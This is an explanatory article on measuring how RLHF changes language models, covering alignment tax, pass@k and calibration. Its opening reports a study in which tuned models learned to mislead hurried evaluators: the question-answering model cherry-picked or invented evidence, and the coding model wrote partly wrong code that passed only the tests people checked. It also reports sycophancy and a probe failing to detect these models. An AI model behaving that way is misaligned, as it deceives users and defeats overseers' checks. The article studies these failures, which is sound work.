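For the question-answering task, a version of Llama-2-7B read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers and argued for it. The researchers trained it once against a reward model built from human judgements of such arguments and once against a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. For the programming task, a version of Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote Python programs. A pilot study had shown that people check programs with about two simple tests, so the reward was 1 for passing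 the two simplest tests in the benchmark and 0 otherwise. The benchmark has an average of 34 tests per problem for checking whether a program is correct.

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 computing and electronics students. They judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing which model had written them, and earned more for correct verdicts. They had three minutes for each question-answering item and ten for each program.

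| Task and reward | Change in approval, percentage points | Evaluators' error rate before RLHF | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. Evaluators did worse than chance at judging answers from the model trained with the task-specific reward. Wen and colleagues also examined only the questions that both versions of the model had answered wrongly. With the task-specific reward, the share of these wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent, and for programs it rose by 18.3 points.

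The evaluators' comments help explain why. The tuned question-answering model cherry-picked or invented evidence and built consistent arguments around it. The tuned programming model wrote less readable code that was partly wrong but still passed the tests people thought to run. No one had deliberately trained either model to mislead.

The evaluators had about three minutes, but a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The study also deliberately used a weak check for the programming reward, and a developer who had all 34 tests would have no reason to train on only two. The study shows what can happen when a reward reflects hurried judgement, but not how often released assistants mislead people who have time to check.

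### Evidence that tuning also makes answers truer

Other results favour tuning. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. The improvement was almost as large when questions selected because GPT-3 failed them were excluded. However, the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

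TruthfulQA scores informativeness separately because a model can avoid false answers by never giving a definite one. When the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, InstructGPT tended to give true but uninformative answers, while GPT-3 was more likely to give confident but false ones. InstructGPT's caution was useful here, but the same tendency probably produced the evasive start to the cannonball answer.

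These gains are compatible with the results of Wen and colleagues. GPT-3 readily continues a question with a popular myth, and a contractor who recognises the myth can teach the model not to repeat it. But hurried readers of a long passage can't teach a model to avoid errors they don't notice.

One proposed way to improve the reward is to collect fresh human judgements during training and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a reinforcement learning run of distance d into k rounds would add b × d × log k to the final gold score, if their fitted constants stay the same from round to round. They didn't test this, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that the benefit of retraining diminishes with each round. *Chasing the Tail* recommends explicit scoring rubrics to separate excellent answers from merely good ones. But *From Preference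 Data to Personalization* (2026) warns that a rubric can teach sycophancy if it counts agreeing with users, or being reluctant to correct them, as being supportive.

Other methods target sycophancy directly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes a constraint that stops post-training from making a model agree with users more, while otherwise keeping the model as close as possible to the one that unconstrained training would produce. Yang and colleagues subtracted a "sycophancy direction" from the internal activity of Olmo 3 Instruct, which lowered its sycophancy, as rated by a language model, from 27 to 16 out of 100. They used only 20 prompts, and the reductions in the other two models were too small to be sure of. Removing suspect training examples has worked less well; in the DPO experiments on Olmo 3, filtering out up to 60,000 preference pairs had little effect on sycophancy.

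Automatic detection of misleading answers isn't reliable either. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input. This method had almost perfectly identified a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on the models Wen and colleagues trained.

### Verifying a sample of answers

The practical check is to verify some of the answers from the preference test and compare the results with the judges' preferences. The people who verify need sources, expertise and enough time, and shouldn't know which model wrote an answer or whether the judges preferred it. For code, they should run thorough tests that weren't used in training. They should record each answer as correct, wrong or non-committal, so that avoiding a question doesn't count as answering it correctly. This check can't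 cover poems or most brainstorming, but it can cover factual claims within longer pieces of advice.

Suppose a researcher verifies 200 pairs of answers, all of them committal, with these invented results:

| Verified result | Pairs | Judges preferred the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 80 | 56 |
| Only the tuned model correct | 50 | 45 |
| Only the base model correct | 20 | 11 |
| Both wrong | 50 | 38 |

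The tuned model's win rate is 75 per cent. It is correct 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the base model, a difference of 15 points with a margin of error of about 8. So the tuned model is more accurate, but accuracy explains only part of its lead. When exactly one answer was right, the judges chose the wrong one in 16 of 70 cases. They also preferred the tuned model in 76 per cent of the pairs where both answers were wrong. Some of the preferred answers may have been closer to the truth, so the researcher should read them before attributing the preference to tone or length.

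To test for sycophancy, a researcher can ask the same questions again with a user's wrong suggestion in the prompt. In a separate run, the researcher can object after the model answers. Each model's score is the share of its initially correct answers that it abandons. The suggestion test also needs a control prompt that mentions an option without endorsing it, because the mention alone may make a model more likely to choose that option. In tests by Yao and colleagues, the neutral sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement.

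## Comparing scores on tasks with known answers

When a benchmark has an answer key, a program can mark thousands of answers faster than a person could check them by hand. The scores can also show whether tuning has made a model worse at something the base model could do, which preference votes easily miss. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax.

To test whether tuning has made a model worse at some tasks, a researcher gives the original and tuned models the same questions, using the prompt format that works best for each, and samples several answers to each question so that one lucky answer doesn't decide the score. The researcher should report each task separately, because a gain in arithmetic can cancel out a loss in translation in an average. The tests should also include tasks the developer didn't train for, where a loss is most likely to go unnoticed.

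### What InstructGPT lost

Ouyang and colleagues found clear losses on four public tests. In SQuAD, the model answers questions about a passage, some of which can't be answered from it. DROP questions require counting or comparing figures in a passage. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most sensible continuation of a short description. The fourth test is translation from French to English. The table gives scores for the models with 175 billion parameters. HellaSwag scores are the percentage correct, while the others measure overlap with a reference answer or translation.

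| Test | Examples in prompt | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | no | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD | yes | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | no | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP | yes | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | no | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag | yes | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English | no | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
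| French to English | yes | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

With examples in the prompt, plain RLHF lowered the model's score by 18 points on SQuAD, 13 on translation, 7 on DROP and 3 on HellaSwag. Scores rose on other tasks. On RTE, which asks whether a passage implies a statement, the score went from 61 to 71 per cent. The model lost 14 points on a pronoun test called WSC, but WSC has only 104 questions, so the margin of error on that difference is about 12 points. HellaSwag has 10,042 questions, so the 3-point drop there is well beyond what chance would explain.

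The DROP scores show why the prompt format matters. Without examples in the prompt, the SFT model scored 12 points below GPT-3. With examples it matched GPT-3, so it could evidently still do the task but answered differently when the prompt didn't show the expected form. RLHF's losses on SQuAD, DROP and translation, however, remained large even with examples.

The marking may account for some of the remaining loss. SQuAD and DROP use a score called F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's words that are in the reference answer) with recall (the share of the reference's words that the model produced):

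F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that has learned to answer customers in full sentences can lose points without misreading the passage. In one DROP question, the passage gives the age distribution of a city and the reference answer is "25 to 44". A model that writes exactly that scores 1. If it writes "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44", only 3 of its 12 words match, so precision is 0.25, recall is 1 and the F1 score is 0.4. Ouyang and colleagues also cut each answer off at the first line break, so a model that began with a blank line would score 0.

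HellaSwag avoids this problem because the model doesn't write an answer. The scoring program compares the probabilities the model assigns to the possible continuations. But assigning these probabilities is close to what pretraining trains a model to do, so the method favours the base model in a different way.

### Repairing the loss

The last column of the table shows the repair that Ouyang and colleagues adopted, the pretraining text that they mixed into InstructGPT's last step. It adds one term to the RLHF objective:

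RLHF objective + γ × average of log π(x) over pretraining text x

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" describes mixing pretraining examples into the tuning, with eight for every answer the model generated and a weight (γ) of 27.8 on them. This doubled the training time. When the prompt included examples, the mixing recovered all the points lost on SQuAD and about three quarters of those lost on DROP and translation, and it put the model above GPT-3 on HellaSwag. Without examples in the prompt, it recovered only 2 of the 14 points lost on DROP. The judges' preferences hardly changed.

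Adding the pretraining text lowered the score on TruthfulQA. With a plain question-and-answer prompt, the share of answers that were both true and informative fell from 75 per cent after plain RLHF to 69 per cent, though GPT-3 scored only 25 per cent. In tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, doubling the length of training also lowered the DROP and SQuAD scores from above GPT-3's to slightly below.

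Ouyang and colleagues tried a seemingly simpler repair on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. They strengthened the KL penalty, which is supposed to keep the model close to where it started, and used GPT-3 itself as the reference. This lowered the reward substantially, and even at 100 times the usual strength it did not fully restore scores on DROP or SQuAD. A likely reason is that the penalty applies only to the model's own answers to customers' prompts. It does not directly penalize changes in how the model processes a passage of football statistics or translates French, whereas pretraining text contains plenty of statistics and French.

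Developers can also repair a model after training has finished. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, averaged the network's weights from before and after RLHF. With θ₀ for the old weights, θ for the new ones and α between 0 and 1, the averaged model is:

(1 − α) × θ₀ + α × θ

The researchers first fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, on conversations with ChatGPT. They then repeatedly sampled answers from it, kept those a reward model scored highest and trained on them. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension declined steadily, while common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined. Stopping early, penalising changes to the weights and training fewer parameters all reduced these losses, but they also lowered the reward. For a given reward, averaging the model's weights from before and after the reward training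 preserved more ability than nearly all of the alternatives.

On two of three benchmarks, it even beat training on pretraining text. This may not contradict the InstructGPT result, because Lin and colleagues used at most four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data, or about 0.01 per cent of the pretraining set. They suspect that such a small sample covers too little of what the model had learned.

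Lin and colleagues use a simplified classifier to suggest why averaging two networks can produce a good one. The two models rely on partly different features of the input, and the average uses both sets, which are less likely to fail together. This helps most where the two tasks have features in common, as they probably do in a network's early layers. Averaging only the early layers raised both the reward and the benchmark scores, so the team developed a version with separate averaging ratios for the early, middle and late layers. This version raised the win rate of Zephyr-7B-β, a DPO-tuned model, against GPT-4 from 8.1 to 9.3 per cent, its reading comprehension score from 37.5 to 38.9 and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2.

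Those gains are small, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that some alignment tax remains. Their "before" model had already been instruction-tuned, so their experiments don't measure any losses caused by SFT.

### Recent models side by side

In most comparisons published in 2025 and 2026, tuned models score far higher than base models on tests of mathematics and code. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, by reinforcement learning on 2,000 mathematics problems, which raised its score on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, from 34.5 per cent to about 75. Karouzos and colleagues tested versions of Olmo 3 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found that the Base model solved 56 per cent on one attempt and the Think model 93 per cent. Within sixteen attempts, every version solved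 94 to 97 per cent.

Yue and colleagues gave their base model no examples, and it often produced badly formatted or nonsensical text, so part of the rise from 34.5 to 75 may come from learning the format.

The tuned model's score also depends on whether it reasons in writing. When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think model skip its reasoning, accuracy fell by 18 per cent on GSM8K and by 32 per cent on both geometry problems and HumanEval, a programming test. A comparison that allowed only short answers would therefore have disadvantaged the tuned model.

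The developers' training data may contain some of the test questions. Karouzos and colleagues searched Olmo 3's post-training data for runs of 13 words or word pieces that also appeared in their 15 tests. The overlap was at most 2 per cent in nine tests, but between 7 and 30 per cent in the other six, which included HumanEval and two sets of competition mathematics. The base model never saw the post-training data, so only the tuned model could benefit from this overlap.

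Neither comparison included translation or a reading test like SQuAD, where InstructGPT had its largest losses. Recent post-training directly targets mathematics and code, so models could improve greatly in those areas and still get worse at tasks for which fewer developers now report results.

### One attempt or many

Most benchmark scores measure pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, and it can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A has a 20 per cent chance of solving any problem in a test on each attempt, while model B always solves 60 per cent of the problems and never the rest. A fails all k attempts at a problem with probability 0.8^k, so its pass@k is 1 − 0.8^k. B's pass@k stays at 60 per cent, so A scores higher when k is 5 or more.

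| Attempts (k) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% |
| 4 | 59% | 60% |
| 5 | 67% | 60% |
| 16 | 97% | 60% |

B is better for someone who asks once and trusts the answer, while A, sampled repeatedly, is better for someone who can check answers automatically, for instance by running code against tests. Without a checker, A's 97 per cent is of limited use, because about 13 of every 16 answers are wrong and the user has to pick out the correct ones.

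To estimate pass@k, a researcher draws n answers to each problem, where n is at least k, and counts the c correct ones. The estimate for that problem is the chance that a random selection of k of those answers includes a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The estimator comes from the paper that introduced Codex. With 16 answers, 3 of them correct, pass@4 is 1 − 715/1820, or 61 per cent. The simpler formula would give 56 per cent for the observed success rate of 3/16, and its estimates are too low on average.

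Pass@k also rewards guessing. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a program that picks at random would get 99 per cent of them right at least once in 16 attempts. The measure suits code, where a guess hardly ever passes a full set of tests, but is less reliable for mathematics problems with short numerical answers.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Pass@k can test whether training taught a model to solve new problems or only made it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Yue and colleagues used it to compare models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and picture-based problems. The starting models were base models for mathematics, but had already been instruction-tuned for code and picture-based problems.

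Trained models scored higher at small k, but the base models caught up and generally overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. On a set of 30 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made correct answers more likely but did not add new ways of reasoning.

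Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the reasoning for the hardest GSM8K problems, the ones a model got right in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts. The base model solved 25 of these, with at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24. The trained model also solved 25, with valid reasoning for 23. The base model's prompt wasn't unusually favourable either, since adding examples might have improved its results further.

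Reduced variety only partly explains why the trained model scores below the base model at large k. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as unpredictable as the base model's, but this narrowed the gap only slightly. Adding a small KL penalty during training left pass@1 about the same but lowered pass@128 considerably, even though the penalty discourages the model from moving away from the base model and so might be expected to preserve its range.

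Some of their other results are less favourable to the base models. In a controlled comparison of six algorithms, all six trained models scored slightly above the base model on MATH500 at k = 256, with 96.4 to 97.4 per cent against 96.2. On 821 harder problems from a set called Omni-MATH, three were level with the base model or less than a point ahead. A clear deficit appeared only with longer training, as the results for one algorithm on the same 821 problems show:

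| Training steps | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Critics of the conclusion reply that longer or different training does extend what a model can solve. The table seems to count against longer training, but it covers only repeated training on the same 2,000 problems. With 128 problems per step, 450 steps amount to about 29 passes over them. By the end, the model solved 42.5 per cent of its training problems on one attempt but only 28.3 per cent of the test problems, which suggests that it was partly memorising. Training for the same time on many more problems might give a different result, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training could take a model past its base. Sampling 32 answers per training problem instead of 8 improved results at large k, though not enough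 to overtake the base model.

There is better evidence for distillation, which trains a model on worked solutions from a much stronger one. Yue and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and it beat its base model at every k. Distillation can supply reasoning that the smaller model would hardly ever have produced itself. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model samples, so it gets no signal from a problem on which every attempt fails.

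The paper offers less evidence for its stronger claim, that all of the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model, than for its pass@k results. The researchers found that the base model gave the trained model's solutions as high a probability as the solutions it tended to write itself, but they checked only 16 solutions to each of two problems. In programming, the trained model also solved at least one problem that its starting model had not.

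All of these models learned from answers that a program could check, not from human preferences, so the results apply to preference tuning only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable to some extent because both kinds of training make some of the answers a model already produces more common. But a reward model can favour wrong answers, so preference tuning could narrow a model's range without the gain in single-attempt accuracy that Yue and colleagues found.

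### New kinds of input

A benchmark score measures how well a model answers that benchmark's kind of question, and tuning may help less on other kinds. Kirk and colleagues reported in 2023 that models trained with RLHF generalised better to new inputs than models trained with SFT alone, but later results are mixed.

In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo 3 7B on preferences from one domain and tested them on another. Models that learned from summaries of Reddit posts had to summarise news articles, and models that learned from answers to engineering questions had to answer cookery questions. A GPT model compared each answer with one written by a person, so the scores are win rates and depend on the judge.

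Preference tuning for summarisation often carried over to a new domain. After SFT on Reddit summaries, Llama won 36 per cent of comparisons on news summaries. Two kinds of preference tuning, both using only Reddit preferences, raised this to 51 and 59 per cent, while a third gave 35. The method that reached 51 per cent on news won 81 per cent on Reddit, a gap of 30 points, compared with 24 after SFT. It therefore generalised better than SFT as measured by its news score, but worse as measured by the drop from Reddit to news.

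Interpreting that drop requires the untuned base model's results. Llama's base model won 45 per cent of comparisons on Reddit and 16 per cent on news, so the 29-point gap existed before any tuning. Olmo's base model had a gap of less than 3 points on the same two tasks.

Preference tuning made Olmo worse at answering cookery questions when both training stages used engineering data. After SFT on engineering answers, the model won 64 per cent of comparisons. DPO on engineering preferences then lowered this to 57 per cent, the same as the base model, and two reinforcement learning methods lowered it to 58. When the SFT stage used cookery answers instead, with the same engineering preferences, the scores for those two methods rose to between 63 and 66 per cent. Karouzos and colleagues found that for summaries, too, success on the new domain depended heavily on the SFT data.

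Llama got the highest score on news without any preference tuning, winning 83 per cent of comparisons after SFT on news summaries that a larger model had written. The judge was also a language model and may have favoured the style of those summaries. Even so, the result suggests that when a tuned model does well on unfamiliar tasks, the preference stage may not be the reason. Where the intermediate checkpoints are available, researchers should run the new tasks on the SFT model as well as the base and final models.

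## Checking whether confidence matches accuracy

A task score counts every wrong answer the same, whether the model gave it a probability of 51 or 99 per cent. That difference matters to anyone deciding which answers to check. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are correct. A model can be calibrated without being accurate. A model that guesses at random on two-choice questions is useless, but it is perfectly calibrated if it gives every guess 50 per cent confidence.

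To measure calibration, a researcher needs a confidence and a verdict for each answer. On a multiple-choice question, the confidence is the probability the model assigns to the letter it chooses. The researcher sorts the answers into groups by confidence, compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy, and averages the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

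Here are invented results for 200 two-choice questions:

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 70% | 50 | 60% | 29 (58%) | 2 points |
| 70 to 85% | 50 | 78% | 33 (66%) | 12 points |
| 85 to 100% | 100 | 90% | 70 (70%) | 20 points |

The calibration error is 13.5 points, or 0.135. The model is overconfident, especially on the answers a user would be least likely to check.

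With 20 answers in a group at 70 per cent confidence, chance alone would give even a perfectly calibrated model an average gap of about 8 points between confidence and accuracy, compared with about 1 point for 1,000 answers. Researchers also group answers differently. Some divide the confidence scale into equal intervals, while others put equal numbers of answers in each group. A base model and its tuned version should therefore be compared on the same questions with the same grouping, and small differences between results in different papers mean little.

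Confidence scores can also be useless when the calibration error is low. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a model can push the error towards zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. The paper describes two other measures. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. The 100 answers at 90 per cent confidence in the table score 0.25, the same as they would at 50 per cent. At 70 per cent they would score 0.21, and the score could be lower still if the model gave higher confidence to the correct answers than to the wrong ones. The other measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random correct answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one. It depends only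 on how the answers rank by confidence, and is 0.5 when confidence carries no information about which answers are correct.

### Why next-token training favours calibration

Nobody scores a base model on calibration during pretraining, but *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why calibration can still emerge. Suppose a model is right only 60 per cent of the time on the questions where it is 70 per cent confident. Lowering its confidence to 60 per cent on all of them would reduce its log loss, from 0.696 to 0.673 if the questions have two choices. Pretraining minimises log loss, so it should already have made such a simple change.

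The paper proves that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. The argument also relies on an assumption, which has partial theoretical support, that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the network to learn.

A reward for correct answers has the opposite effect. Suppose the model gets 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one on the same questions. If it chooses its favoured answer with probability q, its average reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), which is 0.52 at 60 per cent, 0.54 at 70 per cent and 0.60 at 100 per cent. Moving from 70 to 60 per cent, which lowered the log loss, therefore also lowers the reward. As *SanSi* (2026) notes, such a reward trains the model's choice of answer but not its probability.

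Preference tuning has the same weakness. In the formula for the tuned model, when β is 0.5, a reward 1 point higher than a rival answer's multiplies an answer's odds against that rival by e², or about 7.4. If the answer had a 60 per cent probability before tuning and the rival had the other 40, its probability rises to 92 per cent, regardless of how often it is correct. The KL penalty limits this shift but does not compare confidence with accuracy.

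The argument from log loss also depends on the model being able to predict, from the question alone, how often its own answers will mean "Paris", though it doesn't have to predict whether Paris is correct. The model needs this ability because it writes one token at a time. To make answers that mean "Paris" less likely, it has to adjust its probabilities from the first token, before the wording is set. When a model works through a problem step by step, its final answer depends on text it hasn't written yet, so Nakkiran and colleagues expected written reasoning to break calibration even in base models.

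### Grouping answers by meaning

The same answer to an open-ended question can be worded in many ways, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", and no single token's probability covers them all. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore sampled 50 answers to each question, with five examples in the prompt and a temperature of 1, and grouped the answers by meaning. For trivia and factual questions, they used a language model to do the grouping. The tested model's confidence is the share of answers in the largest group, and the model counts as correct if that group matches the reference answer. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 70 per cent.

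More than 650 such tests covered base and tuned models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a sentence. Size made no clear difference to calibration, because a small base model is wrong more often but also less confident. Many tuned models were overconfident.

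Step-by-step reasoning broke calibration on the mathematics problems, as expected, but it made the base models underconfident. On school mathematics, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always correct but often made up only a modest share of the samples. Suppose a model answers each question correctly in 60 per cent of its samples and scatters the rest among different wrong answers. By this measure, it is 60 per cent confident and 100 per cent accurate, a gap of 40 points. But a single sampled answer has a 60 per cent chance of being correct, so 60 per cent is the right confidence for someone who reads only one.

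To test the condition, the team trained small add-ons for five base models to predict, from the question alone, which answers the model would give and how often. When an add-on predicted this accurately, the model was well calibrated. Most of the poor predictions occurred when the model reasoned step by step.

This evidence fits the theory well, though Nakkiran and colleagues used only four datasets and do not expect the result to hold for every kind of question. A base model trained on text that repeats a popular myth, for instance, may be confident in the myth. Rewording a question can also greatly change the distribution of answers, as Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Mapping from Meaning*. Spreading the samples over several paraphrases gave them a better indication of which answers were wrong.

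*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found larger differences with a method that needs less computation. It measured a model's confidence in an answer as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and tested five pairs of base and tuned models on 22,267 factual questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the calibration error rose from 0.018 before tuning to 0.262 after, partly because accuracy fell from 55 to 46 per cent.

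Huang and colleagues' method can make a long answer look more certain than it is. If a model writes six predictable tokens at 99 per cent each and then a name at 50 per cent, the geometric mean of the token probabilities is 90 per cent, whereas the name alone would get 50. The prompts also differed, with worked examples for the base models and a chat format for the tuned models, so they reran three of the tuned models with the base model's prompt. The table shows how many wrong answers each model gave with at least 95 per cent confidence.

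| Model | Base | Tuned, chat format | Tuned, base model's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

The researchers attribute most of the increase to the change in the network's weights, but their counts don't support this for every model. Giving Llama-3-8B the base model's prompt removes 529 of its 619 additional errors, and doing the same for Qwen3-8B removes about two thirds. The weights still matter, because with the same prompt all three tuned models made at least four times as many confident errors as their base models. The exact ratios are uncertain, since the paper elsewhere gives 50 and 1,768 confident errors for Qwen3-8B instead of 92 and 924.

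### Repairing confidence with a temperature

Years earlier, researchers had found that base models were well calibrated and that tuning made calibration worse. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic's base models on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated even on TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions. Calibration depended heavily on the format, and replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse, because the model chose that option too rarely.

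An RLHF model made from the same base models looked badly calibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. For two-choice questions, this adjustment divides the log odds of the chosen answer by the temperature. A confidence of 90 per cent means log odds of 2.20, and dividing by 2.5 gives 0.88, or a confidence of 71 per cent. That is close to the 70 per cent of answers that were correct in the 90 per cent group of the invented table. Confidence in the other two groups falls from 60 to 54 per cent and from 78 to 62 per cent, which makes them slightly underconfident, but the overall calibration error falls from 13.5 points to about 2.

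Adjusting the temperature doesn't change which answer is most likely, so accuracy stays the same. The researcher should choose the temperature on a separate set of questions and use it only when calculating confidence, because a model that wrote whole answers at a temperature of 2.5 would often produce nonsense.

A single temperature can correct the tuned model's confidence only if tuning has sharpened all the probabilities in the same way. In the formula for the tuned model, this happens when an answer's reward rises linearly with its log probability under the base model. If the reward is higher for, for example, a confident tone on some subjects but not others, the shifts differ from question to question and no single temperature can undo them. Kadavath and colleagues called their test a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that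 adjusting the temperature could not fix.

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) included calibration curves from before and after post-training, which showed that the base model was better calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Few developers have since published similar results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3, though they say they may have missed isolated cases.

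### Which training stage does the damage

The GPT-4 curves compare the model before and after all of post-training, so they can't show which stage was responsible. Theory suggests it was the reward, because SFT uses the same loss as pretraining and so should preserve calibration better than preference tuning does. Nakkiran and colleagues found this in the one lineage they split by stage. The base model, Mistral-7B-v0.1, and a version with only SFT were both better calibrated than a version that also had DPO, which was clearly miscalibrated.

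Zhu, Xu and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023). They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on instructions and tested it on ordinary text, names in Wikipedia passages and multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning generally made calibration worse, and nearly every additional pass over the data worsened it further. Applying RLHF afterwards did not make it significantly worse.

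Repeated training on the same data may explain the harm from instruction tuning. The argument from log loss applies to text the model hasn't seen, and a model that keeps training on a small dataset can lower its loss there while its predictions elsewhere get worse. Zhu and colleagues made three passes over their data, and InstructGPT's SFT stage made 16. The choice of data also mattered. Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers generated by a GPT model, did more damage than a more varied set written by volunteers. After one pass over the volunteers' data, the tuned model was better calibrated on multiple-choice questions than the base model.

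The RLHF stage may have changed the model too little to do much harm to its calibration. Zhu and colleagues used LoRA, which adjusts few parameters, and their own experiments had shown that LoRA limits the damage from instruction tuning. They also started from the model they had tuned on Alpaca, so its calibration had already deteriorated. Their result shows that some RLHF runs do little further harm to an overconfident model, but a longer run that changed more of the network might well do more.

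In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) made a more controlled comparison by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same seven tasks separately with SFT, DPO and group relative policy optimisation, the reinforcement learning method described earlier. SFT cut the average calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879, while the other two methods made the model's confidence less reliable.

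But Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already been through reinforcement learning, so SFT was repairing a tuned model. The training data also covered the test tasks and included questions about whether the model's own answers were correct. The experiment is good evidence that the training objective matters, but ordinary SFT on conversations may not help in the same way. Huang and colleagues tracked one Llama lineage through its training stages. They report that SFT made the model's choice of tokens less varied, and that preference tuning then widened the gap between its top-ranked tokens and the alternatives, even when the top-ranked tokens were wrong.

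The evidence suggests that training on a reward tends to make models overconfident, and that SFT can too when it repeats a small or uniform dataset. A researcher who has the intermediate checkpoints should measure calibration after each training stage.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Benchmarks can encourage overconfidence even without human preferences. Kalai and colleagues (2025), cited by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, point out that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. A model with a 20 per cent chance of being right therefore averages 0.2 if it guesses and 0 if it answers "I don't know". Developers who select models by these scores will favour models that always guess. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) finds the same incentive in reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward.

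Kalai and colleagues suggest penalising confident errors more heavily than "I don't know". If a wrong answer lost 3 points and a correct one earned 1, the same 20 per cent guess would score −2.2 points on average, and a model would gain from answering only if its chance of being right was above 75 per cent. A tuned model that declines to answer when its confidence is low could then beat a base model that always answers, even if both have learned the same facts.

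### Confidence expressed in words

A user of a chat assistant normally sees no probabilities, only text such as "I'm 80 per cent sure", a hedge or a refusal. This text can disagree with the token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite studies in which tuned models' stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than their raw probabilities, so a model can be overconfident by one measure and not by the other. Stated confidence can also be too low, as in InstructGPT's needless hedging about the cannonball, and sycophancy can distort it.

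Developers can train stated confidence directly. In one method, which *Reaching Beyond the Mode* attributes to Damani and colleagues (2025), the model writes an answer and a confidence q, and the reward covers both. With a Brier score as the second part and c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

reward = c − (q − c)²

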